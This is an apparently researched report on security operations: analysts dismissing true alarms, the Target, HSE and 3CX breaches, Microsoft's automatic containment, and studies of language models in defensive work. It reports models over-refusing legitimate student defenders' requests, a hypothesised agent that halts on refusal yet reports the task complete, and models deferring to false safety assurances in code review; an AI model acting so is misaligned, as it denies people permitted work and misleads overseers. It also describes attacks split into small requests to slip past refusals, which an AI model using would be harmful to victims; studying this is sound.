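Working analysts do complain about false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their tools often produce them, and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The paper concluded that most of those alarms were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects the activity it is looking for, but the activity has a legitimate reason.

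A furniture seller's alarms show how analysts come to reject correct warnings. Attackers sometimes enter "drop table", a database command that deletes a table, into web forms. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off the alarm for this attack. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off because a real attack would trigger it too.

Dismissing such an alarm is a good override because the analyst has information the tool lacks. In other cases, interviewees explained suspicious traffic after learning that a customer had just bought the company at the other end, or that its staff didn't work on Fridays. Layman and Roden cite a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

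Analysts can struggle to judge an alarm when they don't know what harmless activity could have caused it. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the experiment's software and its 73 alarms, which were based on real ones from the researchers' university. Some of the hardest for participants were false alarms in which a traveler's phone connected through its home country while the traveler logged in abroad. The playbook explained this near the end, and the researchers suspect that participants missed or forgot the explanation.

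An analyst who has correctly closed fifty alarms as routine activity may give the same explanation for a real attack and close that alarm just as quickly. Familiarity can also mislead analysts when the suspicious program is one the company installed itself, as with the 3CX phone software in 2023. Analysts' knowledge of their own network can go out of date, too. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 15 of 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for judging alerts. One interviewee's team spent time on a burst of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

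A dismissal based on local knowledge can be hard for a colleague to check. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of one SOC on real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. They may have known more than they could put into words, or just followed habit. The 83% figure doesn't show how many of their errors were dismissals of true alarms and how many were escalations of false ones.

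Analysts trust some alarms more than others. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts had little respect for alarms from commercial tools that gave no reason, and more for alarms from rules they had written for their own network. Some analysts were under pressure to accept doubtful warnings. Those at companies that monitor other firms' networks passed many alarms on to customers, partly because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines.

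These interviews are mainly about older tools. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used security tools based on machine learning, and most of the SOCs were British and in the security sector. But people who use AI make a similar complaint. For *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid (2025) surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mostly through LinkedIn. Only 19% reported high trust in AI recommendations, and one respondent called AI "good at patterns, bad at context". The trust people report may not match how often they override a tool.

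### When the tool makes an early mistake

An analyst may also reject a true warning because the tool misled her weeks before. In the simulated triage task run by Malamas and Koutras, participants who met misleading recommendations early tended to stay skeptical. They kept checking the system by hand and often overrode it, even after it began to get alerts right. Others gradually came to accept its advice, made faster decisions and disagreed with it less and less. Some switched between the two approaches depending on the alert, but a pattern usually held once it had formed. A serious failure was more likely than a gradual improvement to change people's trust.

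Some early doubt is reasonable. If a tool gets one of its first three recommendations wrong, an analyst has seen it fail a third of the time. If it gets the next thirty right, the failure rate she has seen falls to 3%, and she should override it less. But in a real SOC, she may never learn that those thirty were right. If she dismisses a true warning and nobody investigates further, she will count it as another false alarm, and her distrust will seem justified.

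Malamas and Koutras report that participants also accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the system's tone when explaining why. Participants became more accepting sooner when the system often expressed high confidence, and more slowly when its confidence varied. They also agreed more often with visually prominent recommendations. Assertive wording could temporarily persuade even skeptics, but they took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts. A tool that honestly reports uncertainty might therefore fail to persuade people who already distrust it.

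Malamas and Koutras give no sample size, effect sizes or statistical tests, so the size of these effects is unknown. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the researchers could not have assigned some people to early errors and others to late ones. The "misled" participants may have been the ones who noticed the early mistakes because they were already more skeptical. A better test would randomly assign one group to see the errors at the start and another to see the same errors at the end.

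### Measuring both biases in one task

*What is Human in Judgment?* tried to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion together. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and university-educated. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received randomly right or wrong advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

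The researchers counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 9.0% of trials | 3.9% of trials |
| Algorithm aversion | 45.1% of trials | 44.4% of trials |

On these figures, both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the other group, but no less prone to rejecting good advice. The researchers concluded that reducing one bias does not automatically reduce the other.

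The aversion figures are probably much too high. The paper says the researchers counted only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals (1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets) are about as large as if they had included every easy trial with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those trials, so a 45% aversion rate across all of them would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice. That is hard to believe on an easy task. More likely, many people had already given the right answer and kept it, and the researchers counted this as rejecting the AI. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

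The cadets changed their answers more often when the description of their adviser mentioned extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when it said that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public changed its answers about equally often with either description.

Results from an aircraft identification task are only an indirect guide to SOC work. The easy images contained everything participants needed to find the right answer, whereas an analyst may have to search several systems or ask a colleague. Participants also made up their own minds before seeing the advice, while an analyst usually starts from the tool's alarm. Finally, participants had not been through months of false alarms and had no local knowledge they could use to explain a warning away.

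## What part did rejected warnings play in known breaches?

In three well-documented breaches, security tools detected the attackers days or weeks before the worst damage, but nobody stopped them in time. Only some of these failures were overrides. At the retailer Target, analysts probably considered a warning and decided not to pursue it. Staff at Ireland's health service either didn't read or didn't understand most of their warnings. Many customers of 3CX, which makes business phone software, discussed the warnings and concluded they were false positives.

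These tools detected suspicious files or behavior and raised an alarm, and some could also block or delete what they found. Unlike the AI agents that now triage alerts, they could not investigate a case or answer an analyst's questions. The distinction is not sharp. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists the Target breach and describes the detection tool as an AI system. Still, the cases are better evidence of how organizations treat an unexplained alarm than of how they would treat an agent that explains its verdict.

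### Target, 2013

Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool made by FireEye six months before the attack. Specialists in Bangalore monitored Target's computers around the clock and passed anything suspicious to the SOC in Minneapolis.

The attackers entered Target's network on November 12, 2013, with a refrigeration contractor's login details. By November 30 they had infected most of the cash registers with software that copied card numbers, and that day they installed more malware to send the stolen data out of the network. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which committee staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, lists the warnings. Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behavior around November 28 on the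 same server that FireEye's tool later flagged. FireEye's tool raised urgent alerts on November 30, and again when the attackers updated their malware around midnight on December 2. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", but according to Banker & Tradesman's *Target Missed Early Alert Of Credit Card Data Breach*, they also included details of the servers that would receive the stolen data.

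The team in Bangalore notified the security team in Minneapolis on November 30, but accounts differ on what happened next. Riley and colleagues, who interviewed more than ten former employees, wrote that the Minneapolis team did not react. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes Target's spokeswoman as saying that the security team had evaluated a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target's chief financial officer also told senators that security staff had evaluated some of the activity (Mulligan, 2014, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*).

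Neither of them identified that activity as the FireEye alerts. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Bloomberg passage saying that company investigators went back through the logs and found those alerts after the US Department of Justice had told Target about the breach. This suggests that nobody had an open case on the alerts.

The SOC had many other events to review. Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the SOC, and that analysts opened dozens of cases daily. At 300 events a day, the team would have received about 3,900 between the first FireEye alert and the Justice Department's call on December 12.

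FireEye's tool could also have deleted the malware without waiting for an analyst, but Target's security team had turned this function off, according to two people who audited FireEye's role after the breach. Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*, quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. Customers generally turned the function off because it was known for wrongly flagging data as malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target may have had a different reason.

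Automatic deletion on November 30 would have come before the stolen data began to leave the network on December 2. But it might not have ended the attack. The card-copying software on the registers was a separate program, and the attackers, who updated their tools twice within three days, could have tried again.

Target removed the malware from nearly all its registers on December 15. By then the attackers had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan put the company's response costs for one quarter at $61 million. A senator put the cost to banks and credit unions at about $200 million.

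Target's analysts overrode the FireEye alerts if the company's account is accurate and covers those alerts. The alternative is that nobody in Minneapolis examined them, and former employees would have seen the same inaction either way. An override seems more likely, since Target had little to gain by admitting that its staff had misjudged the evidence. Turning off automatic deletion was a configuration choice that left the response to the analysts. A staff shortage explains less here, because Target had one team watching around the clock and another to investigate.

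### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. The fullest account of the attack on it is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE's board commissioned. PwC relied on documents and interviews and did not verify everything independently, but it criticized its client harshly, which makes its findings easier to believe.

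On March 18, an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On March 31, antivirus software on that employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two programs that ransomware groups often use, but did not block them because it was in monitor mode. Investigators found no significant activity by the attacker in the next five weeks. From May 7, the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers and then on several more. It was in monitor mode there too, so it did not block the program.

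The HSE had few people who could act on the alerts. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in cybersecurity roles, including two students, and most came from general IT. It had no security operations centre, and nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock. The security operations team learned of the server alerts only when an outside supplier emailed about two servers on May 12. The supplier emailed again on May 13 about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems.

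After the first email, the HSE ran the scans the supplier had requested. After the second, the security team asked colleagues to restart servers. Nobody declared a security incident or called in the emergency response service the HSE already had under contract. According to PwC, this was because staff lacked the expertise to understand what the detections meant and had no procedure to guide them.

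On the evening of May 12, staff at a hospital that PwC calls Hospital A also warned the HSE that their network had been compromised and that the activity seemed to come from the HSE. HSE staff investigated the next day and concluded that Hospital A was the source of the threat. They did not connect the hospital's report with their own antivirus alerts.

The attacker launched the ransomware at about one in the morning on May 14. The HSE shut down all its IT systems, and many health workers went back to pen and paper. HSE managers estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the IT environment. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key within a week.

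Other organizations on or connected to the same national health network also had warnings, and two of them stopped the encryption.

| Organization | Warning | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Cobalt Strike on servers from May 7; supplier's emails on May 12 and 13 | Scans and a request to restart servers | Widespread encryption |
| Hospital C | Cobalt Strike on two systems, May 10 | Asked its supplier, which called the risk low | Encryption |
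| Hospital A | Alerts of malicious activity, by May 12 | Hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords, changed firewall settings | No encryption |
| Department of Health | Supplier's alert, May 13 | Contacted the national cybersecurity center, hired responders, installed EDR software | Ransomware blocked on the vast majority of systems |

The HSE's supplier sent its first email a day before the Department of Health got its alert, so a late warning does not by itself explain the HSE's failure. PwC concludes that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE. That seems right, although the HSE's network was large, old and poorly mapped, and would have been difficult to secure in a day or two. Hospital A still suffered some harm, because the attacker had already browsed folders and opened files there.

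Very little of this involved people rejecting a security tool's warning. The tools were not blocked on March 31 because of a configuration choice, and it is unclear whether anyone saw the alert. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts, so the HSE could no longer establish which detections had reached it. Nobody read the alerts from May 7 for five days, and the people who then handled them weren't trained to recognize an attack in progress. Lack of skilled staff is the best single explanation for these failures. The HSE did reject Hospital A's warning, but that was a disagreement between people.

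Hospital C made nearly the opposite mistake by believing too readily that its software had worked. Its staff were suspicious enough to ask for advice, but the supplier told them the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. This is closer to the false all-clears in Microsoft's phishing trial than to a rejected warning.

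### 3CX, 2023

In March 2023, attackers whom researchers have linked to North Korea hid malicious code in an update to 3CX's desktop phone application. The company had signed the update digitally, which normally assures customers that a program comes from its stated maker. The update did come from 3CX, but only after the attackers had tampered with it.

The security company SentinelOne saw a spike in behavior-based detections of 3CX's application on March 22. A customer posted the warnings on 3CX's forum the same day and asked whether other antivirus products were raising them too, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. The warnings mentioned code injection, in which one program inserts instructions into the memory of another. SentinelOne has an interest in being seen as early, but the customers' posts confirm the date.

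Both the customers and 3CX could have acted. Some customers reasoned that a signed program from a known maker was probably harmless and wrote exclusions for it. 3CX's support team did not join the discussion until March 28, when it advised customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer replied that the two companies should talk to each other, but the 3CX representative said there were too many antivirus vendors to call. SentinelOne knew what the program was doing, and 3CX could have checked whether its code was supposed to do that, so together they might have established whether the warnings were correct.

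On March 29, SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and Sophos published alerts about the compromise. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* quotes 3CX's chief executive as saying that the company had received a report of the problem that evening. This account is hard to reconcile with a week of posts on the company's own forum and a reply from its support staff.

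At some companies, a security tool had already blocked the application. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes customers who complained that the company's product had shut down their call centers, including one that could not make or receive calls for a day. Some customers overrode the block and, according to the company, "learned painful lessons". Palo Alto Networks sells the product and published this account in a promotion nearly three years after the attack. The account is poor evidence of the harm that followed because it doesn't say how many customers overrode the block or what happened to them.

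According to the same account, Palo Alto Networks' own researchers needed almost a day to work out why their product had blocked the update. The malicious code was disguised as plain text and loaded into memory by a method that thousands of legitimate programs use. An analyst at a call center, with no explanation from the tool and no working phones, could hardly have worked it out faster.

But 3CX also had a web-based version that needed no installation, which it recommended once it had confirmed the attack. Customers who could switch to it might have kept their phones working and left the block in place while they waited for an answer.

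The malware stole data from web browsers. Sophos reported that the attackers then most often opened an interactive command shell, which let them run commands on the victim's machine. 3CX's security chief said the vast majority of systems with the malicious files "were in fact never infected", meaning that the files had stayed dormant, but the company had an interest in a low estimate. The wrong decision may have had no serious consequences for most customers, but they could not have known that when they made it.

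#### Why a clean scan would not have settled it

A cautious analyst might have sought a second opinion from VirusTotal, a website that checks an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus engines. A clean result would have been weak evidence that the update was safe, because such scans are good at recognizing malware that someone has already identified, and this malware was new. SentinelOne's warnings came from monitoring the program as it ran, whereas a scan may examine only the stored file, where the malicious code was disguised. The engines' results also aren't independent, because engines that look for the same known signs will miss the same new attack.

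Suppose, with invented figures, that the scanners pass 99% of harmless signed updates and 90% of updates that attackers have recently tampered with. If an analyst thought there was a 20% chance of tampering before the scan, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 18.5%, however reassuring it felt.

The valid signature was weak evidence too, since it showed only that the update had come through 3CX. An AI agent that relied on these two checks could make the same mistake. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts.

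Of the three cases, 3CX is the clearest example of override. Customers read the warnings, considered them and decided that the tool was wrong. 3CX did not operate its customers' tools, but it was the only party that could have corrected their mistake, and it dismissed the warnings too.

### Correct dismissals leave no breach report

In the week the 3CX attack became public, Microsoft Defender classified many harmless links to the video-call service Zoom as malicious. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, wrote at the time that these false alarms had flooded security teams and might have led them to ignore valid alerts.

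An analyst could have reasoned that both products came from established companies and had worked without trouble for years, so a sudden wave of warnings about either was probably a fault in the security tool. That reasoning was correct only for Zoom. The 3CX warnings did contain a better clue, because they described suspicious behavior by the program itself. But legitimate programs can behave in similar ways, and analysts who had just spent hours clearing Zoom alerts had a new reason to distrust their tools.

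Mistaken dismissals may look worse in hindsight than they were. An investigator already knows which server the attackers used and can look up its alerts, but the analyst saw those alerts in a queue with many others. Dark Reading's *Be Careful Beating Up Target* defends Target on these grounds and estimates that a company like it gets hundreds if not thousands of alerts a day from many separate systems. This defense is weaker for the HSE, whose supplier had picked out the important alerts and emailed them to the security team.

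Selection bias is a harder problem, because investigators examine dismissals only after a breach. Suppose that Target's SOC received 300 events a day and opened cases on 50. It would have dismissed 250 a day, or about 91,000 a year. If five of those had been signs of a real attack, more than 99.99% of the dismissals would have been correct, but the public would have heard only about the five errors. Those errors would not show whether the analysts were good at their job, and neither would the high percentage, because accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare.

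Collecting more breaches would not show how often a dismissed warning turns out to be true, or whether analysts would do better to dismiss fewer. In the breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus, for example, staff reportedly took almost 60,000 alarms for false positives. That case adds to the evidence that people can dismiss true warnings on a large scale, but journalists found it the same way as the others, by looking for missed alarms after a theft. The experiments on false alarms have their own weaknesses, but they also count correct dismissals.

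Successful responses to warnings are hard to find for a similar reason. Outsiders know in detail how Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health acted on their warnings largely because the same attack severely disrupted the HSE, whose board then paid for a review.

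## What happens when the system overrides or refuses the operator?

Target and the HSE both had tools that could have deleted or blocked the malware, but had configured them to leave that step to people. Many SOCs now let the system act first. This gives an attacker less time, but a mistaken verdict takes effect before anyone can object.

A system can work against its operator in three ways: by acting before the operator has decided anything (for example, suspending an account), by refusing a request, or by disputing what it is told. Whether it disputes or accepts what it is told matters when a SOC uses it to check the work of a person or another tool. The evidence on automatic action comes from vendor documents, a few incidents and one small lab test. The evidence on refusals comes from a student competition, and the evidence on disputes comes from experiments in which language models reviewed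 code.

### How automatic attack disruption works

Suppose an attacker has stolen the accountant's password, used her account to reach file servers, and begun encrypting files. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. An odd login or a burst of encryption might have an innocent cause, but together they are much stronger evidence of an attack. The software then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls and cuts them off.

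Some actions are more disruptive than others. Microsoft says the software can leave the accountant's account active and have protected devices refuse its connections, instead of suspending the account. A newer action, still in preview in mid-2026, isolates a computer from almost everything except the security services. For critical machines, the software blocks traffic more selectively, which Microsoft says helps keep essential infrastructure running.

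The software acts only when its confidence is high enough. Microsoft defines confidence as the detector's precision and says it keeps this at 99% or higher for containment, based on data from real use. It runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them, and its experts continue to review their actions afterwards. With a threshold this high, the software must leave less certain cases to analysts, and some of those will be real attacks. Microsoft's overview gives no figure for recall.

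Microsoft has published a timeline of one case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at 9:23:20. With no analyst involved, the software selected the computer for isolation at 9:25:02 and had isolated it by 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection.

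Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, and the response time is measured only from detection. By then, the employee had already opened the file and, according to the timeline, the attacker's second program was running. Still, few analysts could have read an alert, investigated it and isolated the machine in about two minutes.

Analysts learn about an automatic containment after it happens. The incident gets an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner, and each contained account or device gets a label. To reverse the action, an analyst selects the account or device and clicks a button, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The analyst now has to reverse a containment if it was wrong, instead of deciding beforehand whether to start it.

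In Microsoft's version for small businesses, where attack disruption is on by default, only people with the Security Administrator role can release a device or account. A night-shift analyst with read-only access could see that the system had locked out the wrong person but could not restore that person's access.

Microsoft says that SOCs usually re-enabled suspended accounts after reviewing the incident. In one example, 44% of the suspended accounts were still disabled two weeks later, which Microsoft took as a sign that nobody needed them. That may be right, but neither finding shows how often the system suspended an account by mistake. SOCs also re-enable correctly suspended accounts once the owners have new passwords, and they may never notice a mistaken suspension if nobody complains.

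### When the defense looks like an attack

Even a correct containment can confuse analysts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, about an incident in spring 2025. An employee had typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Microsoft's software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realize their own security software was responsible. They mistook the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and started an emergency escalation that involved the security leadership.

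Enriquez also built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attacker using several of them. The software disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, which made the domain inaccessible. Ullrich, the SANS dean who described the flood of Zoom alerts, told CSO Online that attackers can delay a company's response by deliberately triggering such shutdowns if the company leaves these features unconfigured.

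Someone really was behaving like an attacker, so the detection would count as correct when measuring precision. The problem was the size of the response, which precision does not measure. The test does not show how likely this problem is in a large company, where an attacker might reach only a few of several thousand accounts. Microsoft did not comment on the paper.

### What operators can exclude

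An obvious safeguard is to exempt an emergency administrator's account, and Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt groups of devices and network addresses too. Excluding a group of devices also affects other automated investigation and response on them. To switch attack disruption off completely, a customer must open a support case and explain why. The customer will then receive the alerts without the automatic actions.

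Microsoft told CSO Online that it recommends targeted exclusions over opting out. But an account that could reverse a mistaken lockout is also a valuable target for attackers, and if it is excluded, the software would not contain it. A company that excludes such an account needs another way to protect it and detect its use.

The automation settings can also mislead administrators. They can put a group of devices on a "semi" level of automation, at which the software needs a person's approval for some or all of its repairs. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can still act at that level without approval, so choosing "semi" does not ensure that a person approves every containment.

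The same guide warns that other automation can accidentally reverse a containment. Some companies run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account. If attack disruption suspends the accountant's account, the script may re-enable it while the attacker is still using it. One automated system would then have overridden another without a person reviewing either action.

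### What a wrong containment costs

The harm from a mistaken containment depends on what the account or machine was doing and how quickly someone can undo the mistake. At 99% precision, about 1,000 of every 100,000 containments would be mistakes. Many would lose someone a morning's work, but a mistake on a hospital system could do much more harm. Reports of mistaken blocks often describe the fault without measuring the damage, and one of the better-measured cases is old and did not involve AI.

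In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified an essential Windows file as malicious. The US government alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (US-CERT, 2010) said that the error affected computers running one version of Windows XP. McAfee's software quarantined the file and shut down the computer, after which Windows crashed or restarted endlessly, according to Silicon UK's *McAfee Update Breaks Windows XP Systems*.

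InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported that this happened to 50,000 PCs at one multinational company, and that a technician had to repair each one by hand. At ten minutes per computer, the repairs would have taken more than 8,000 hours. A third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms. A hospital spokeswoman quoted in Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* said they were still admitting people with gunshot wounds and other potentially fatal injuries. Kentucky state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

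The McAfee case shows that the harm from a mistake depends heavily on how easily it can be reversed, though it isn't evidence of how often today's systems make mistakes. McAfee could correct its update within hours, but the broken computers could not start Windows to receive the correction. A computer that Microsoft's software has isolated keeps running and stays connected to the security services, so an analyst can release it remotely, unless the software has also disabled the analyst's account.

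More recent errors have also affected many organizations at once. In April 2025, a new Microsoft tool for detecting leaked passwords locked people at numerous organizations out of their accounts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that administrators suspected false alarms because the affected accounts had unique passwords. One administrator reported about six blocked accounts. Microsoft traced the problem to errors in its internal logging of tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. In September 2026, Microsoft Defender classified ordinary Google links as malware and blocked them, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026).

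An analyst who misjudges a login usually locks out one person, but a vendor's faulty update can cause the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day. A system with a low average error rate may therefore run for months without a wrong containment and then produce hundreds at once, when the vendor's support staff are busiest.

### Refusing a defender's request

A refusal does less damage than a mistaken containment, because the analyst can still do the work another way. But it can delay her, and during an attack she may have little time to spare. Analysts ask language models to explain malicious code, find weaknesses in their own systems and write commands that shut an intruder out, which are much the same things an attacker might ask for.

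*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, looked at how three models from 2024 responded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

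They used software to search the responses for phrases typical of refusals and counted three kinds. A hard refusal was a plain "I can't help with that". A soft refusal gave an explanation or sent the student elsewhere, for instance to a professional. Degraded assistance was general guidance that avoided usable details. The refusal rates combine all three, so they include some cases where the student got a vague answer. The phrases also included warnings about misuse, so the software may have counted some helpful answers as refusals because they came with a warning.

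| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
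| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may not apply to the assistants that analysts use now. The study's findings on what seems to trigger a refusal are more useful than the rates.

Requests with attack terms were 2.7 times as likely to be refused, but the published rates imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained such terms, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. One that used the overall meaning of a request did well, while one that used only attack terms and statements of authorization did little better than chance. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, so avoiding attack terms would not have solved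 the problem.

### Does it help to say "I'm authorized"?

Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the competition was official, got more refusals than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often make false claims of this kind.

Alternatively, students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. The comparison in the table can't rule this out, because the requests with such statements differed from those without them. The researchers therefore rewrote refused requests without the statement, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

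This is better evidence, but if the researchers rewrote only the refused requests, as their description suggests, the refusal rate could only fall. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so some refusals might have disappeared without any change in wording. In a fairer test, the researchers would also rewrite the requests the models had answered, and resubmit the originals unchanged for comparison.

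Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both attack terms and a statement of authorization. The published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests, so this figure is based on about five refusals. It is reasonable to conclude that claiming authorization didn't help these students, but much less certain that it hurt them.

Refusals may disrupt an AI agent's work more than an analyst's, because an analyst can rephrase a question or open a manual. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that meets a refusal halfway through cleaning up an intrusion might stop, leave the system exposed and still report the task as complete. They did not test any agents, but the scenario matters because developers often begin an agent's instructions by stating that it is authorized to do security work.

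### Attackers send the same words

Developers have a good reason not to believe these statements, since anyone can type one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security company Irregular, asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files containing passwords, copy them and erase the activity logs. The models refused when the request's introduction stated a malicious purpose and complied when it did not, although the actions were identical.

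Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by what the answer would enable someone to do, whatever purpose the user states. They rate each request on five dimensions:

- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- *Offensive risk* is how much harm that attack could do.
- *Technical complexity* is how much expertise the answer would supply.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve a system's security.
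- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often defenders make such requests in normal work.

Scanning a company's own code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. If the user also asks for a program that exploits whatever the model finds, the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets and run the program against them, the model would be doing nearly all of the work. Defenders rarely need to collect every password file and erase the logs, so a developer could reasonably refuse the password request whichever of the two introductions it came with.

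This approach would probably help with hardening, the task that the models in the student competition refused most often. Closing weaknesses is routine defensive work and seldom helps an attacker much. The approach would help less with malware analysis, where a defender and an attacker may want the same explanation. Judging requests by content gives both the same answer, but a developer still has to decide whether the benefit to the defender justifies helping the attacker. Linder and colleagues leave that decision to each organization. They also describe their ratings as structured expert judgment, not objective measurement.

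The two papers disagree about who bears the burden of refusals. Campbell and colleagues argue that it falls most heavily on defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards or trick the ones that have them. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of attacks causes much of the total harm, so a developer might accept many unnecessary refusals to stop one serious attack. They cite GTG-1002, a powerful 2025 attack built from many requests that each contributed little. That case weakens the argument that attackers have no need for mainstream models. It is also a problem for the content-based approach, which rates one request at a time. Linder and colleagues accept that developers would need other controls to catch a series of requests.

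Campbell and colleagues want models to consider real authorization, since security teams already record who may do what. A developer could verify a defender's identity and employer before granting access, which would be harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. But the student competition tested only typed claims of authorization, so it can't show how much verified access would reduce refusals, or how well it would work if an attacker stole a verified defender's account.

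### When the AI checks someone else's verdict

A SOC can also use an AI system to check a decision, such as when a colleague closes an alert or a scanner marks a program as safe. The check is useful only if the AI will disagree when the decision is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that searched code for security flaws.

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of program functions, each made up of a version with a known flaw and a repaired version. A model read one function, along with notes from an analysis tool, and judged the function vulnerable or safe. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a flawed function contained a necessary safety check, or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked one. The model could refute either kind of false note by reading the code. They tested 11 model configurations from four vendors, though not all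 of them on every pair.

False assurances made several models miss flaws. One of them, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flaws when it had true notes and 64% when it had false assurances about the same parts of the code. In a later test of seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes improved it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

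The false assurance replaced true notes that often pointed to the function's flaw, so part of the drop may come from losing that warning. True notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws by about six points compared with no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant. The loss from believing the assurance may therefore be smaller than 11 points.

The models' written answers are clearer evidence that they treated the two kinds of error differently. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Most of the other models showed a similar gap. One exception, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

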